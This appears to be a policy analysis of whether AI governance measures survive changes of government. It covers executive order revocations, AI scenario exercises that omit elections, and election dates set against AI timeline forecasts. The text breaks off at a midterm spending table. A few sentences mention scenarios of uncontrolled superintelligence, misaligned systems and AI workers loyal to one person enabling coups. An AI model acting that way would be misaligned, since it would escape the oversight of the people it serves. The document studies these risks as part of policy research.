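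A policy can also erode without being repealed, so a study that counts only repeals would record some eroded policies as survivors. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) studies what happened to major American reforms after public attention faded. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but later Congresses gradually added new ones without repealing the act. Airline deregulation lasted better because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it.

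### How policies gain defenders

The airlines are an example of *policy feedback*, in which a policy changes who has power and what they want, so that its beneficiaries later defend it. The classic case is Social Security, America's public pension system, because tens of millions of people would lose if it were repealed.

Even a policy with little legal force can last if it strengthens the groups that benefit from it. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* gives the example of cannabis. The Obama administration told federal prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing drug laws against people who followed state cannabis rules. Legal cannabis businesses grew under this policy and gained political influence. Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, formally withdrew the guidance in January 2018, but two years later there was no clear sign that federal enforcement had resumed.

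The "Mexico City policy", which denies American funding to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, has had the opposite history. Since Reagan introduced it in the 1980s, Democratic presidents have ended it and Republican presidents have brought it back. Presidents also reversed an order on what federal contractors must tell workers about unions with each change of party in 1993, 2001 and 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service. In both cases the parties have strong and opposing supporters, and neither version of the policy creates a group powerful enough to stop the next reversal.

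Foster also gives a reason to be careful when comparing executive orders with laws. Groups too weak to get a law through Congress may settle for an order, and they may still be too weak to defend it when an opponent takes office. Stronger groups win a law and can also protect it. Orders would then fail more often than laws even if both were equally easy to repeal. Foster accepts that laws may also be harder to repeal, so both explanations can hold. But if his argument is right, putting a weakly supported AI policy into law would protect it less than the record of other laws suggests.

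Compute reporting gave almost nobody a reason to defend it. A few companies did the paperwork, and their answers were confidential, so the public could not see any benefits the policy might have had. The safety institute had more to offer because it could run tests with classified information that companies lacked, and every White House official who worried about a new model had a reason to want its help.

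### Why a 75% survival rate misleads

Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders by January 2026, or about 64%, according to a count by The Washington Times (2026). In general, 75% of executive orders are never revoked, and that figure on its own might have made Biden's AI order look fairly safe. The newspaper noted in a summary of the same report that two of Biden's major laws, on infrastructure and on semiconductor manufacturing, were still in place.

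The 75% figure is an average over orders that mostly have little in common with Biden's. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017) reported that presidents had reversed only 12% of the 4,244 orders issued from Harry Truman to Obama, a count that seems to leave out the 1986 purge. They reversed orders at nearly the same rate whether or not the White House had changed parties, probably because most orders are routine. A president has no motive to revoke an opponent's order on the line of succession in some department, and thousands of such orders raise the survival rate but are little evidence of whether contested orders survive.

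Better comparisons were available in 2023. Biden had revoked 42 of Trump's orders in his first 100 days, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. Trump had issued 220 orders in his first term, by the count of Rudalevige (2026), in *Swept Away*. That gives a revocation rate of

42 ÷ 220 = 19% in little more than three months.

Lowande and Poznansky's statistical model gives a similar answer. Its simplest version assigns a number to each political condition, adds the numbers up and converts the total into a probability. Biden's AI order had mutable outcomes and dated from a period of divided government, and it passed to a president of the other party whose own party controlled Congress. For such an order the total is

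−2.395 + 0.518 + 1.455 − 0.979 = −1.401,

and the chance of revocation in the next term is

1 ÷ (1 + e^1.401) = 0.20.

The four terms are a baseline, the effect of divided government at signing, the effect of an opposing successor, and a correction for cases with both. The model was published after 2023, but all its data are older than that.

Both methods therefore suggest a risk of about 20% for an ordinary order if a Republican won in 2024. But the AI order was far more prominent than most, and Trump promised during the campaign to rescind it. Such a promise from a leading candidate is better evidence than any average, so analysts should have raised their estimates well above 20% once he made it.

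According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's executive orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. In January and February 2025, Trump revoked 91 of Biden's, 67 of them in the first-day order that also ended the AI reporting duty. (Rudalevige counts 78 revocations that day because he includes presidential memoranda.) Trump also revoked Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors, which had lasted through ten presidencies.

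Two presidents in a row, from different parties, revoked their predecessors' orders en masse, which suggests that historical revocation rates now understate how often contested orders will be revoked. That is only two cases, though, and a president less hostile to his predecessor might revoke fewer.

### What the research would have predicted in 2023

The table shows how these findings apply to the American initiatives. No state had a frontier AI law in 2023, so the last row describes what an analyst would have expected of such a law if one had passed.

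| Instrument | Prediction | What happened by December 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on compute reporting | At serious risk under an opposing president; finished guidance lasts longer than continuing duties | Revoked on the first day; much of the finished work stayed available | Right direction, risk too low |
| Safety institute without its own statute | The work continues, perhaps under another name or agency, and its purpose drifts | Same agency, two new names, narrower mandate, little published | Good |
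| Voluntary company promises | Nobody formally ends them; companies let them weaken | Uneven compliance, some weaker frameworks, a new set of promises | Fair, but the research is thin |
| State frontier law | Probably lasts its first years, with some risk of amendment | California's law in force, New York's about to start, no federal preemption | Good, but too early to count for much |

The first row is the hardest test because the research produces a number. One of its findings, on divided government, would have wrongly predicted a longer life for Biden's order because Republicans held the House when he signed it. That finding assumes a president moderates an order to avoid provoking Congress, but moderation offers little protection when a successor revokes dozens of orders together without discussing their contents.

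The prediction that "the work continues and its purpose drifts" is correct for the institute, but it would fit many possible outcomes, from a cosmetic change to an office that nobody consults. The research also provides little information about timing. Many of these studies focus on what happens when one government inherits another's policies, but most of the damage to the institute came later, in 2026.

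These studies mostly don't cover promises. The closest evidence comes from international relations, where some scholars argue that governments abandon informal agreements more easily than formal ones because breaking a formal pledge harms their reputation more. Companies might behave similarly, but they also face a kind of competition that treaty partners usually don't.

The state laws have survived so far, which is what almost any theory would have predicted. If each faced the 4% to 5% yearly risk of a young federal programme, the chance that all three would get through one year unchanged would be about

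0.955³ = 87%.

Their survival is therefore very weak evidence that they are more durable than average. Colorado's legislature replaced the state's broader AI law two years after passing it, so the risk is real. Federal programmes are also an imperfect guide, because state laws face the added risk that Congress will override them.

Survival studies have a further limitation: they track whether a policy is revoked, not whether its goal is later revived through another policy. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed one of his own that invited companies to give the government early access to their models. Thrower's data would count Biden's order only as revoked, even though the goal of having officials examine advanced models before release lost its legal basis and later regained part of it under the same president.

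## Do AI scenario exercises include elections and changes of ideology?

Six of the scenario exercises compared here build their futures from a stated list of parameters. None of the six varies an election result, a governing party's ideology or a change of leader, though four do include some politics by varying relations between states. Research on executive orders could have warned an analyst in 2023 that Biden's AI order was vulnerable, but only if the analyst had thought to test a change of government, and the analyst would not have got that idea from the exercises compared here.

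### What counts as including politics

A scenario exercise can treat domestic politics as a parameter or as a fixed detail of the story. If it is a parameter, analysts can compare two futures that differ only in who governs and see whether a goal does acceptably in both. They can't make that comparison when the writers have chosen the political outcome in advance. For example, a scenario in which a friendly government wins in 2028 can't show what an unfriendly one would have done to a testing institute.

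Rivalry between countries needs to be counted separately from changes of government within them. American governments of both parties have competed with China over AI, but Biden required developers to report large training runs and Trump ended that requirement. A scenario grid that varies only how intensely countries compete would put both presidents in the same cell.

The usual definition of a strategic parameter does not exclude elections. In its 2024 review of scenario methods, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, allows a parameter to describe "the status of active policy agendas", such as whether international safety standards exist. It adds that one actor may be able to influence a parameter that another has to treat as fixed. An American election fits this description, since the parties can influence it but a British official planning a testing agreement has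 to take the result as given.

### The large grids of 2022

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked whether European Union competition law would still work as AI advanced. The longer version of their study, as Convergence Analysis describes it, has four variables with three values each (the main constraint on progress, its speed, the capability of AI and the number of leading developers). A fifth, with six values, covers whether those developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. That gives

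3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

Working through 486 futures by hand would have taken too long, so Hua and Belfield assessed each variable by itself. This approach can miss effects that appear only when variables are combined. In an example from Convergence Analysis, a late arrival of advanced AI might be better than an early one if alignment is hard, but worse if it is easy.

The shorter version, Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), adds the technical design of AI systems as a variable. Enforcement also depends partly on whether regulators have enough independence, resources and expertise. A new government could change all three, but in this analysis the pressure on regulators comes from AI. A company that grows rich from advanced AI might provoke a backlash and closer scrutiny, or it might capture its regulators.

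Hua and Belfield conclude that competition law would remain strong in many futures, but this assumes that regulators still want to use it. Their variables don't cover changes such as the European Commission's turn towards competitiveness in December 2024, which could strengthen or weaken enforcement.

At the US government's National Intelligence University, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, built a much larger grid. It has 14 parameters, which they call dimensions, and 47 possible values. Four of the parameters have four values and ten have three, so the number of combinations is

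4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544.

(Those figures imply 46 values, so either the count of values or the multiplication is slightly off.)

None of the political-sounding items among the 14 is a measure of whether the president has changed, though a change of president could affect any of them. "Actors" is the kind of organisation that leads in developing advanced AI, and "region" is the part of the world that leads. "Race dynamics" covers economic and geopolitical competition, and "international governance" covers the bodies in place when advanced AI arrives. If American companies led the field in both December 2024 and February 2025, the region and the actors would be the same on both dates, although the federal reporting duty existed only in December.

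Kilian and colleagues used general morphological analysis, which checks values in pairs and discards pairs that can't occur together, so they did not have to examine 15 million futures one at a time. The 14 parameters form 91 pairs, which contain 981 pairs of values. Adding a parameter with two values, such as whether the governing party changes, would double the number of combinations but add only 92 pairs of values to check, so the size of the grid was no obstacle to including elections.

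They also asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each value, and used the ratings to arrive at four scenarios. Experts could rate only what the questionnaire contained, as with the surveys of favoured policies in 2022 and 2023.

In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), Clarke and colleagues mapped disagreements about catastrophic AI risk as a network in which each hypothesis can make others more or less likely. Convergence Analysis counts 26 parameters in the model that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, each with sub-parameters. An analyst can represent a policy directly by changing one of these parameters, but mistakes in the model affect the result. The project produced one model rather than a set of alternative futures, so it is not included in the count of six.

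### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, developed its first set of AI scenarios with more than 70 experts in 2023, while Rishi Sunak was prime minister. It published them in April 2025 under Keir Starmer, so the project itself spanned a change of government.

The office began with five uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, the level and distribution of use, and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

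The second set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out on 15 June 2026. It makes the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty and places each on a five-point scale, which would allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The office again developed five:

- **Slow Burn:** progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected.
- **Open Frontier:** progress slows, but widely available models still cause considerable disruption.
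- **Augmented Growth:** progress continues and most jobs adapt.
- **Transformation Economy:** progress continues and AI pushes people out of many tasks.
- **Take-Off:** progress accelerates sharply and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

A change of ideology was one reason for the update. The Government Office for Science notes that American policy had moved from prioritising safety to prioritising growth. But the team decided that the 2023 uncertainties still covered the main questions about AI's future, and did not add the direction of American policy to them. It did rename four, including "Safety", which became "Security". The stated purpose was to make the titles clearer, though the AI Security Institute, which had made the same change to its own name, had worked on the project.

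The 2026 scenarios deliberately leave out all British policy interventions so that officials can test any policy against them. This is sensible for the policy being tested, because a scenario that already included it would predetermine the result. But the scenarios also leave out anything a later British government might do to that policy. Officials could use them to learn whether a testing institute would help during rapid AI progress, but not whether the institute would still exist by then.

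Five weeks after publication Burnham dissolved one of the two bodies that had collaborated on the scenarios, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

### Two exercises that set domestic politics aside

The clearest evidence comes from Advanced AI Possible Futures, a set of scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, prepared between August 2024 and April 2025. The CFG team started with 25 parameters that might change major decisions about AI. One was the outcome of the 2024 US presidential election, but the team later dropped this parameter.

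They then kept nine that were neither too early nor too late in the chain of causes. They dropped the election because it was "upstream". The team wrote that the next administration's policies would be "highly influential", but mainly through other factors, such as export controls, the release of open-weight models (which anyone can download) and rivalry with China.

That reasoning works if an election affects the outcome only through the nine remaining parameters. But an election can also affect it more directly. For example, Trump could end the compute reporting duty without any change in the size of America's lead over China.

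Each of the nine parameters is a yes-or-no question, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. They arrived at five scenarios and ten endings, which CFG arranges by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is.

Two of the questions are about government decisions. One is whether the United States and China have both launched huge national AI projects. The other is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. The second has only "yes" and "no" as answers, with no separate answer for an agreement that a later president abandons.

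Politics still affected the scenarios. The 2024 election took place in the same month as the team's structured sessions with outside experts, and CFG later updated the scenarios to reflect Trump's return to the presidential race. The election result was known by the time the work ended, but some of the scenarios run to 2032, past the next presidential election, so the same uncertainty still applies to them.

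The other exercise that mentions domestic politics comes from Canada. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, brought about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published the results in 2026. Their grid combines five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers:

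5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations.

The five scenarios range from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list other variables that the scenarios mostly leave out or silently assume, including "political context", especially in the leading AI powers, and invite readers to vary these themselves. The workshop took place in the month Mark Carney became Canada's prime minister, a month before a national election.

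Their description of a world with two state-controlled superintelligences makes such an unstated assumption. In it, each government runs its system through the military, with the same oversight and balance of powers as before. For a world with only one superintelligence, they distinguish American from Chinese control and government from company control, but not one American administration from the next. A president who lost an election would presumably hand the system to an opponent with different aims, and that change could matter as much as whether a company or the government had built it.

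### The count

The table lists each exercise's parameters and shows how far they cover politics. "Partly" means that a parameter concerns developers that may be states but does not describe how countries treat one another.

| Exercise | Parameters | Combinations | Scenarios developed | Relations between states | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and Belfield, 2022 | 5 in the longer version | 486 | None; variables assessed separately | Partly | Not a parameter; discussed as an effect of AI |
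| Kilian and colleagues, 2022 | 14 | 15,116,544 | 4 | Yes | Not a parameter |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2022 | 26 | Does not apply | None; a single risk model | Outside the count | Outside the count |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 5 | 32 | 5 | Yes | Not a parameter |
| CFG, 2025 | 9, from 25 candidates | 512 | 5, with 10 endings | Yes | Election considered and dropped; a story detail |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, workshop 2025 | 3 | 30 | 5 | Partly | Named but not varied |
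| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 6 | 15,625 | 5 | Yes | Not a parameter; British policy excluded |

Of the six exercises other than Clarke and colleagues', four include relations between states as a parameter and two partly do. None includes elections, party ideology or changes of leader as a parameter, though two, from CFG and CIGI, list domestic politics among the things that could matter.

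Convergence Analysis also discusses two simpler exercises. The economist Anton Korinek varied only the arrival date of human-level AI, and Anthropic varied only the difficulty of making AI safe. Counting them would raise the total to eight, but exercises with one parameter are little evidence of which others Korinek or Anthropic would have added.

### Politics as something AI might damage

Elections appear in one of CFG's nine parameters, but as something AI misuse could affect, not as a cause of changes in AI policy. The parameter is whether safeguards can prevent large-scale misuse of AI, and one of its measures of serious misuse is a shift of more than 3% in election outcomes.

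Other passages on domestic politics mostly have the same direction. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* warns that AI workers loyal to one person could make coups possible even in established democracies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota fear that a small faction in a company or government could use a superintelligence to make its rule permanent, and they recommend stronger checks and balances. A coup would be far worse than the repeal of a reporting rule, but an analyst can't learn how an ordinary, lawful change of government would affect an institute or a testing agreement by preparing for a seizure of power.

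CFG's grid leaves out politics, but its advice still includes political predictions. In the same analysis, CFG expected the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend because it had taken over three years to pass. The Digital Omnibus then went from proposal to law in only eight months. CFG may still be right that lawmaking is slow compared with AI, but its prediction about the act would have been easier to question if the grid had included later politicians' willingness to keep the act as a parameter.

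### How far six exercises can take the claim

The six come from Convergence Analysis's review and from later government and think tank exercises that publish their parameters. They are not a random sample, and two are editions of the same British project. They are also too few to show that an omission is universal. Even if 39% of all exercises included domestic politics, a random sample of six would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

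Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite seven other AI scenario studies, and only CFG's is in the table. An exercise built around a change of government could easily be among the rest, or in a field such as defence planning, in work that isn't labelled AI governance. The evidence therefore shows that some prominent exercises leave elections out of their parameters, but not that nobody has modelled them.

The count also excludes narratives such as *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, because they tell a continuous story instead of combining parameters. A story that runs past November 2028 can give the US presidential election a winner, but that is a detail of the story, not a parameter with alternative results. The long narratives that the Government Office for Science and CFG wrote around their parameters could likewise include an election without varying its result. A white paper from the appliedAI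 Institute, in Germany, is excluded because it describes its contents as projections of one driver, not as full scenarios. It offers European decision-makers three views of the next 36 months that differ in how fast AI's capabilities grow.

Private exercises are the largest gap, because governments, intelligence agencies and AI companies have good reasons to plan for elections and equally good reasons not to publish the results. A civil service would cause trouble for itself by circulating a scenario in which its own minister lost office, while a company could discuss the same scenario freely in private. Even the Ottawa workshop barred participants from revealing who said what. Published exercises still matter because they are the ones outside researchers and funders can use when choosing which goals to support.

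## Why are elections and ideology usually left out?

By 2019, AI governance researchers had a clear warning about changes of government. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) asked whether, after a government adopted a policy to reduce AI risk, the next administration would "simply walk it back". They also asked how a "flip-flop of ideology" would affect policies associated with the previous administration.

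They thought that researchers had concentrated on what governments should do about AI and had mostly ignored how governments make and keep policies. In one example, they wrote that asking a nationalist administration to give the United Nations a larger role would probably fail, but that two countries might still cooperate to prevent accidents. Trump's later agreement with China on an incident channel fits that prediction.

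But Perry and Uuk wanted to start a conversation and raised these questions without answering them. Someone building a scenario grid would have found a warning in their essay but no method for acting on it.

### Reasons that scenario writers give

Of the exercises compared earlier, only CFG's has a stated reason for dropping an election. The team left it out because the result was too far "upstream" of the decisions they cared about.

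Other planners leave politics out because they treat government policy as something they choose rather than part of the world they face. The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its 2026 scenarios for this reason. Similarly, one of climate researchers' new standard scenarios freezes climate policies as they stood in 2025. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives a clearer baseline for measuring the effect of new policies.

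But officials who choose a policy in 2026 don't get to choose the government of 2030, or the governments of other countries.

Analysts may also leave out elections and ideology because including them multiplies the number of scenarios. Convergence Analysis shows how to combine three arrival dates for human-level AI with three levels of alignment difficulty, which gives nine scenarios. An analyst would have to repeat all nine for each political outcome. The table shows the work involved in scoring 20 goals at ten minutes per score (both figures are invented).

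| Political outcomes | Scenarios | Scores for 20 goals | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 180 | 30 hours |
| Two | 9 × 2 = 18 | 360 | 60 hours |
| Three | 9 × 3 = 27 | 540 | 90 hours |
| Three at each of two elections | 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 | 1,620 | 270 hours |

Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason through a grid of up to about four to six parameters, depending on how many values each one has. A grid of timelines, alignment difficulty and politics has only three. So size could explain why a study with a dozen parameters didn't add another, but it is a poor explanation for a small exercise like the Ottawa workshop, which had three. Convergence Analysis describes the limit in general terms and doesn't apply it to elections, so using it to explain their absence is partly guesswork.

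### Explanations that rest on inference

The people behind these exercises don't offer the remaining explanations themselves, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Scenario writers may leave out elections and ideology partly because they know more about computing than about parties and legislatures, which would fit Perry and Uuk's complaint that policymaking is neglected. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hua and Belfield were studying competition law and officials took part in the British and Canadian exercises.

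Fear of seeming partisan is another plausible reason. American charities can lose their tax exemption if they support or oppose a candidate, and British civil servants must be impartial. Neither rule forbids a scenario about a change of government, but a cautious manager might cut one anyway. The British scenarios fit this explanation, but they fit the Government Office for Science's own reason equally well.

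Finally, some writers may expect AI to transform the economy and the state so much that the next election seems unimportant. The attention to coups and loss of human control in several exercises fits this view. But it is a weak reason to leave out elections that come before AI is that powerful, because a testing institute has to survive those elections first.

### How climate research left politics out

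Climate research is a useful comparison because its scenarios have a longer history and some of its researchers have explained in print why politics was missing. Most studies of climate futures start from five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe how societies might develop over the century. Researchers put these into integrated assessment models, which combine climate science and economics to estimate, for example, how much a carbon tax would cut emissions.

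*Climate policy models need to get real about people* (Peng, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) argued that climate policy models lacked "a crucial factor: politics". In France, a proposed rise in fuel tax helped to set off large protests in 2018, and the government backed down. Many politicians now prefer measures such as fuel-economy standards, because voters are less likely to notice the cost. A model designed only to find the cheapest way to cut emissions would not account for this. Nor would it account for the political effects of success, such as when subsidies for wind and solar power created industries that pushed for more investment.

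Five years later, Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues reported in *Climate futures require politics* that most global scenarios still had no figures for things like the quality of institutions or the rule of law. Some researchers had produced such figures, but they calculated them from the economic and social variables already in the pathways, and the results look too optimistic. In the written story for the "regional rivalry" pathway, the rule of law gets worse, but the projections show it staying level or improving slightly. Leininger and colleagues therefore think current scenarios probably overestimate how feasible climate action is.

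AI exercises carry a similar risk when they treat politics mainly as something AI might damage. Unless the writers give governments another reason to change, a policy can look safe simply because nobody in the scenario has tried to end it.

Leininger and colleagues blame the omission on barriers between disciplines and political scientists' limited interest in modelling the global future. Peng and colleagues add that papers with many authors, which are normal in the natural sciences, are riskier for junior political scientists who want promotion. These explanations come from climate researchers describing their own field, so they are better evidence about climate research than about AI governance. But they suggest that political scientists and scenario builders can keep working separately for years even when both would gain from cooperating.

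### Attempts to model political limits and public opinion

Peng and colleagues rated 11 possible improvements to climate models by usefulness and feasibility. They thought the quality of government would be difficult to represent. Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024) tried to represent it in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*. They compared the most cost-effective ways of limiting warming with alternatives that also accounted for institutional, geophysical and technological limits. The institutional limits mattered most, and they considerably reduced the chance of keeping warming below 1.6 °C.

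Their measure of institutions was how effectively governments carry out policies. This helps identify plans that a weak state could not deliver, but it would not show when a highly effective government changes its mind. In January 2025, the American government stopped wanting compute reports, although it was no less able to collect them.

*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) came closer to modelling what governments want. Its model divides the public into people who support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral. People move between these groups, partly because they tend to adopt the opinions around them. The model represents climate policy as a single carbon price, which rises or falls with public opinion. A setting called "status quo bias" determines how large a majority it takes to change the price. The model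 also includes policy feedback, so past changes can make later ones easier or harder.

Moore and colleagues fitted some of the model's settings to past data, including opinion polls from nine rich countries, and ran it 100,000 times to 2100. The runs fell into five groups, whose average warming ranged from 1.8 °C to 3.6 °C. The largest group, with 48% of the runs, averaged 2.3 °C. In just over 5% of runs, climate policy came decades late, usually because opinion spread slowly and political institutions were slow to respond to it.

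The model generates climate policy instead of taking it as an input, which is an achievement. Moore and colleagues also found that the responsiveness of political institutions helped explain why some runs ended with much more warming than others. But the settings stay fixed during each run, so institutions can't be reformed or decay. The carbon price represents all the rich OECD countries together, and the rest of the world follows after a delay. A model like this can show support for a policy growing or fading, but not a new president revoking an order on their first day in office.

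The seven scenarios that Van Vuuren and colleagues published in April 2026 take a simpler approach. (Van Vuuren also co-wrote the 2021 critique.) The previous set included worlds with no climate policy at all. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that the new set covers what happens if current policies continue, get stronger or get weaker. In the scenario with the highest emissions, governments roll back their climate policies. In the medium scenario they keep the policies of 2025, and in others they strengthen their policies at earlier or later dates.

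The scenario definitions don't depend on any political party. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that a rollback could come from a loss of public support, local opposition to wind farms, or worries about jobs in fossil fuel industries. They had to keep the set of scenarios small because climate models need a lot of computing time.

However, a small set of scenarios can make it hard to separate the effects of different factors. The rollback scenario also includes slower progress in clean technology and more interest in fossil fuels, so comparing it with the medium scenario can't show how much of the extra warming comes from the rollback itself. An AI grid that combined a hostile government with short timelines in a single "bad" scenario would have the same problem.

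### The case for leaving politics out

Parties' positions on AI have kept changing since 2023, which is a strong argument against basing scenarios on parties. In 2023, a "Labour wins" scenario for Britain might reasonably have included binding rules on frontier developers, and a "Trump wins" scenario would probably have left out outside audits of AI companies, but both would have been wrong. Republicans also disagree with one another, as Steve Bannon and David Sacks did over testing, so it is harder to predict AI policy from party than one might expect.

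Naming parties could also do harm. If a think tank published a grid in which a testing institute does well under Democrats and closes under Republicans, Republicans would have a reason to see the institute as their opponents' project, and the grid might help cause the closure it describes. Perry and Uuk warned that people with something to lose could politicise the debate about superintelligence, and compared this with the tobacco industry's influence on cancer research. No scenario exercise has clearly made an AI policy partisan, but the risk is serious for any goal that needs support from both parties.

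A larger grid may also be less useful, even if analysts have time to fill it in. Because only a goal's worst score counts, adding scenarios can lower its result but never raise it. Suppose a goal has a 95% chance of passing in any one scenario, and that the scenarios are independent. Its chance of passing the whole screen is

- 0.95⁹ = 63% with nine scenarios
- 0.95²⁷ = 25% with 27.

Real scenarios overlap, so the drop would be smaller. But a sufficiently hostile government could close almost any institute that has no statute of its own. If every grid included such a government, nearly every goal that depends on the state might fail, and funders would learn little about which ones to prefer. Peng and colleagues give a related warning that large additions to climate models can make it hard to tell which factors drive the results.

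These are good reasons to leave named parties and long series of elections out of a grid, but weaker reasons to assume that every future government will support the goal.

### Governments without party labels

A cheaper option is to describe governments only by how they treat the goal:

- a supportive government funds it and uses its results
- an indifferent government leaves it in place but does little to renew its money, staff or access
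- a hostile government uses its legal powers to end it or change its purpose.

Analysts who describe a government as, say, "hostile", without reference to elections or ideology, don't have to predict party positions. This approach also covers ideological reversal, since a government's description can change without an election. Readers may still guess which party the analyst has in mind, but the same description can fit different parties at different times.

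The labels "supportive" and "hostile" work best when analysts apply them to one goal at a time. In 2026 the Trump administration supported voluntary tests of new models but opposed compulsory licensing, so either label would have been misleading for its position on "AI safety" as a whole.

Even with only three kinds of government, nine scenarios become 27. Analysts could reduce the work by considering a hostile government only for goals that have passed the technical screen. If that is still too much for a short exercise, they can at least state their assumptions. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that people who base AI policy on an assumption state it and consider what would happen if it were wrong. For the testing institute, analysts could add one sentence saying that every score assumes future governments will keep it open and let it work. This adds no scenarios, but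 readers still have to work out how much the goal is worth if the assumption fails.

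## How do election dates line up with forecasts of advanced AI?

Donald Trump's successor will take office on 20 January 2029, just over 25 months after early December 2026. Some forecasters expect major advances in AI before that date, while others expect them a year or two later, or decades later. Whether the advances come before or after the change of government matters for any policy that the new government might end. A testing institute that closes in 2029 will already have done its most important work if the most dangerous systems appear in 2028, but it can't test systems that appear in 2031.

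### The electoral calendar

The US Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term, so a new president will take office in January 2029 even if the Republicans win. The dates below for Germany and Britain are the latest possible.

| Event | Date | Months from early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New US Congress | Early January 2027 | 1 |
| French presidential election | April 2027 | 4 to 5 |
| US presidential and congressional elections | 7 November 2028 | 23 |
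| US presidential inauguration | 20 January 2029 | 25 |
| German federal election | By late March 2029 | At most 28 |
| European Parliament elections | June 2029 | 30 |
| British general election | By 15 August 2029 | At most 32 |

France will have a new president first, because Emmanuel Macron has served two terms in a row and can't stand again. The United States, Germany, the European Union and Britain could then all vote between November 2028 and August 2029. A goal that depends on these governments working together, such as shared methods for testing models, could lose several supporters in quick succession.

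Germany and Britain could also vote sooner. Germany's last election, in February 2025, came seven months early because the governing coalition had collapsed. Burnham became Britain's prime minister without a general election. The table therefore shows only the changes of government that analysts can date in advance.

### What the forecasts are about

People often compare forecasts of "advanced AI" as if they all concerned one event. The ones below concern five.

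| Milestone | What would count | Date | Compared with 20 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI project | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | About 7 months before; about 17 months after |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | AI carries out larger research projects by itself | Target of March 2028 | About 10 months before |
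| "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus) | One system passes four tests, including a conversation test and a video game | Median of August 2028 | About 5 months before |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median of October 2032 | Almost 4 years after |
| Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | About two decades after |

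A median here is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two automated-coder medians come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, published in April 2026. The two dates fall on opposite sides of the inauguration, so people who work together and share a definition disagree about which president will probably be in office when the event happens.

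OpenAI's date is a target the company set for itself, which makes it weaker evidence than a forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached an earlier step, a "research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI based that judgement on its own measurements.

The figures from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, date from July 2026 and combine forecasts from about 1,800 people for one milestone and 1,900 for the other. The forecast dates for the two milestones are four years apart, probably in part because the harder one requires a robot.

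The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.) The dates in the table assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80% chance. The chance that it arrives by 2050 is therefore roughly

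0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Six presidential elections will take place before then. But these dates may be too late, because the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

The best political strategy depends on the timing of the *decisive period*, when companies and governments make choices about very powerful AI that nobody can easily undo. None of these milestones quite marks that period. An automated coder might start it by speeding up AI research. If the speed-up took a year or more to produce dangerous systems, the next president would still face the hardest decisions even if an automated coder arrived in mid-2028.

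### The midterms of 3 November 2026

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They gained nine Senate seats from the Republicans, their largest midterm gain there since 1958, and will hold the chamber by 56 seats to 44, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). They will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House.

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit.

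| Network | What it wants | Spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation of AI | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
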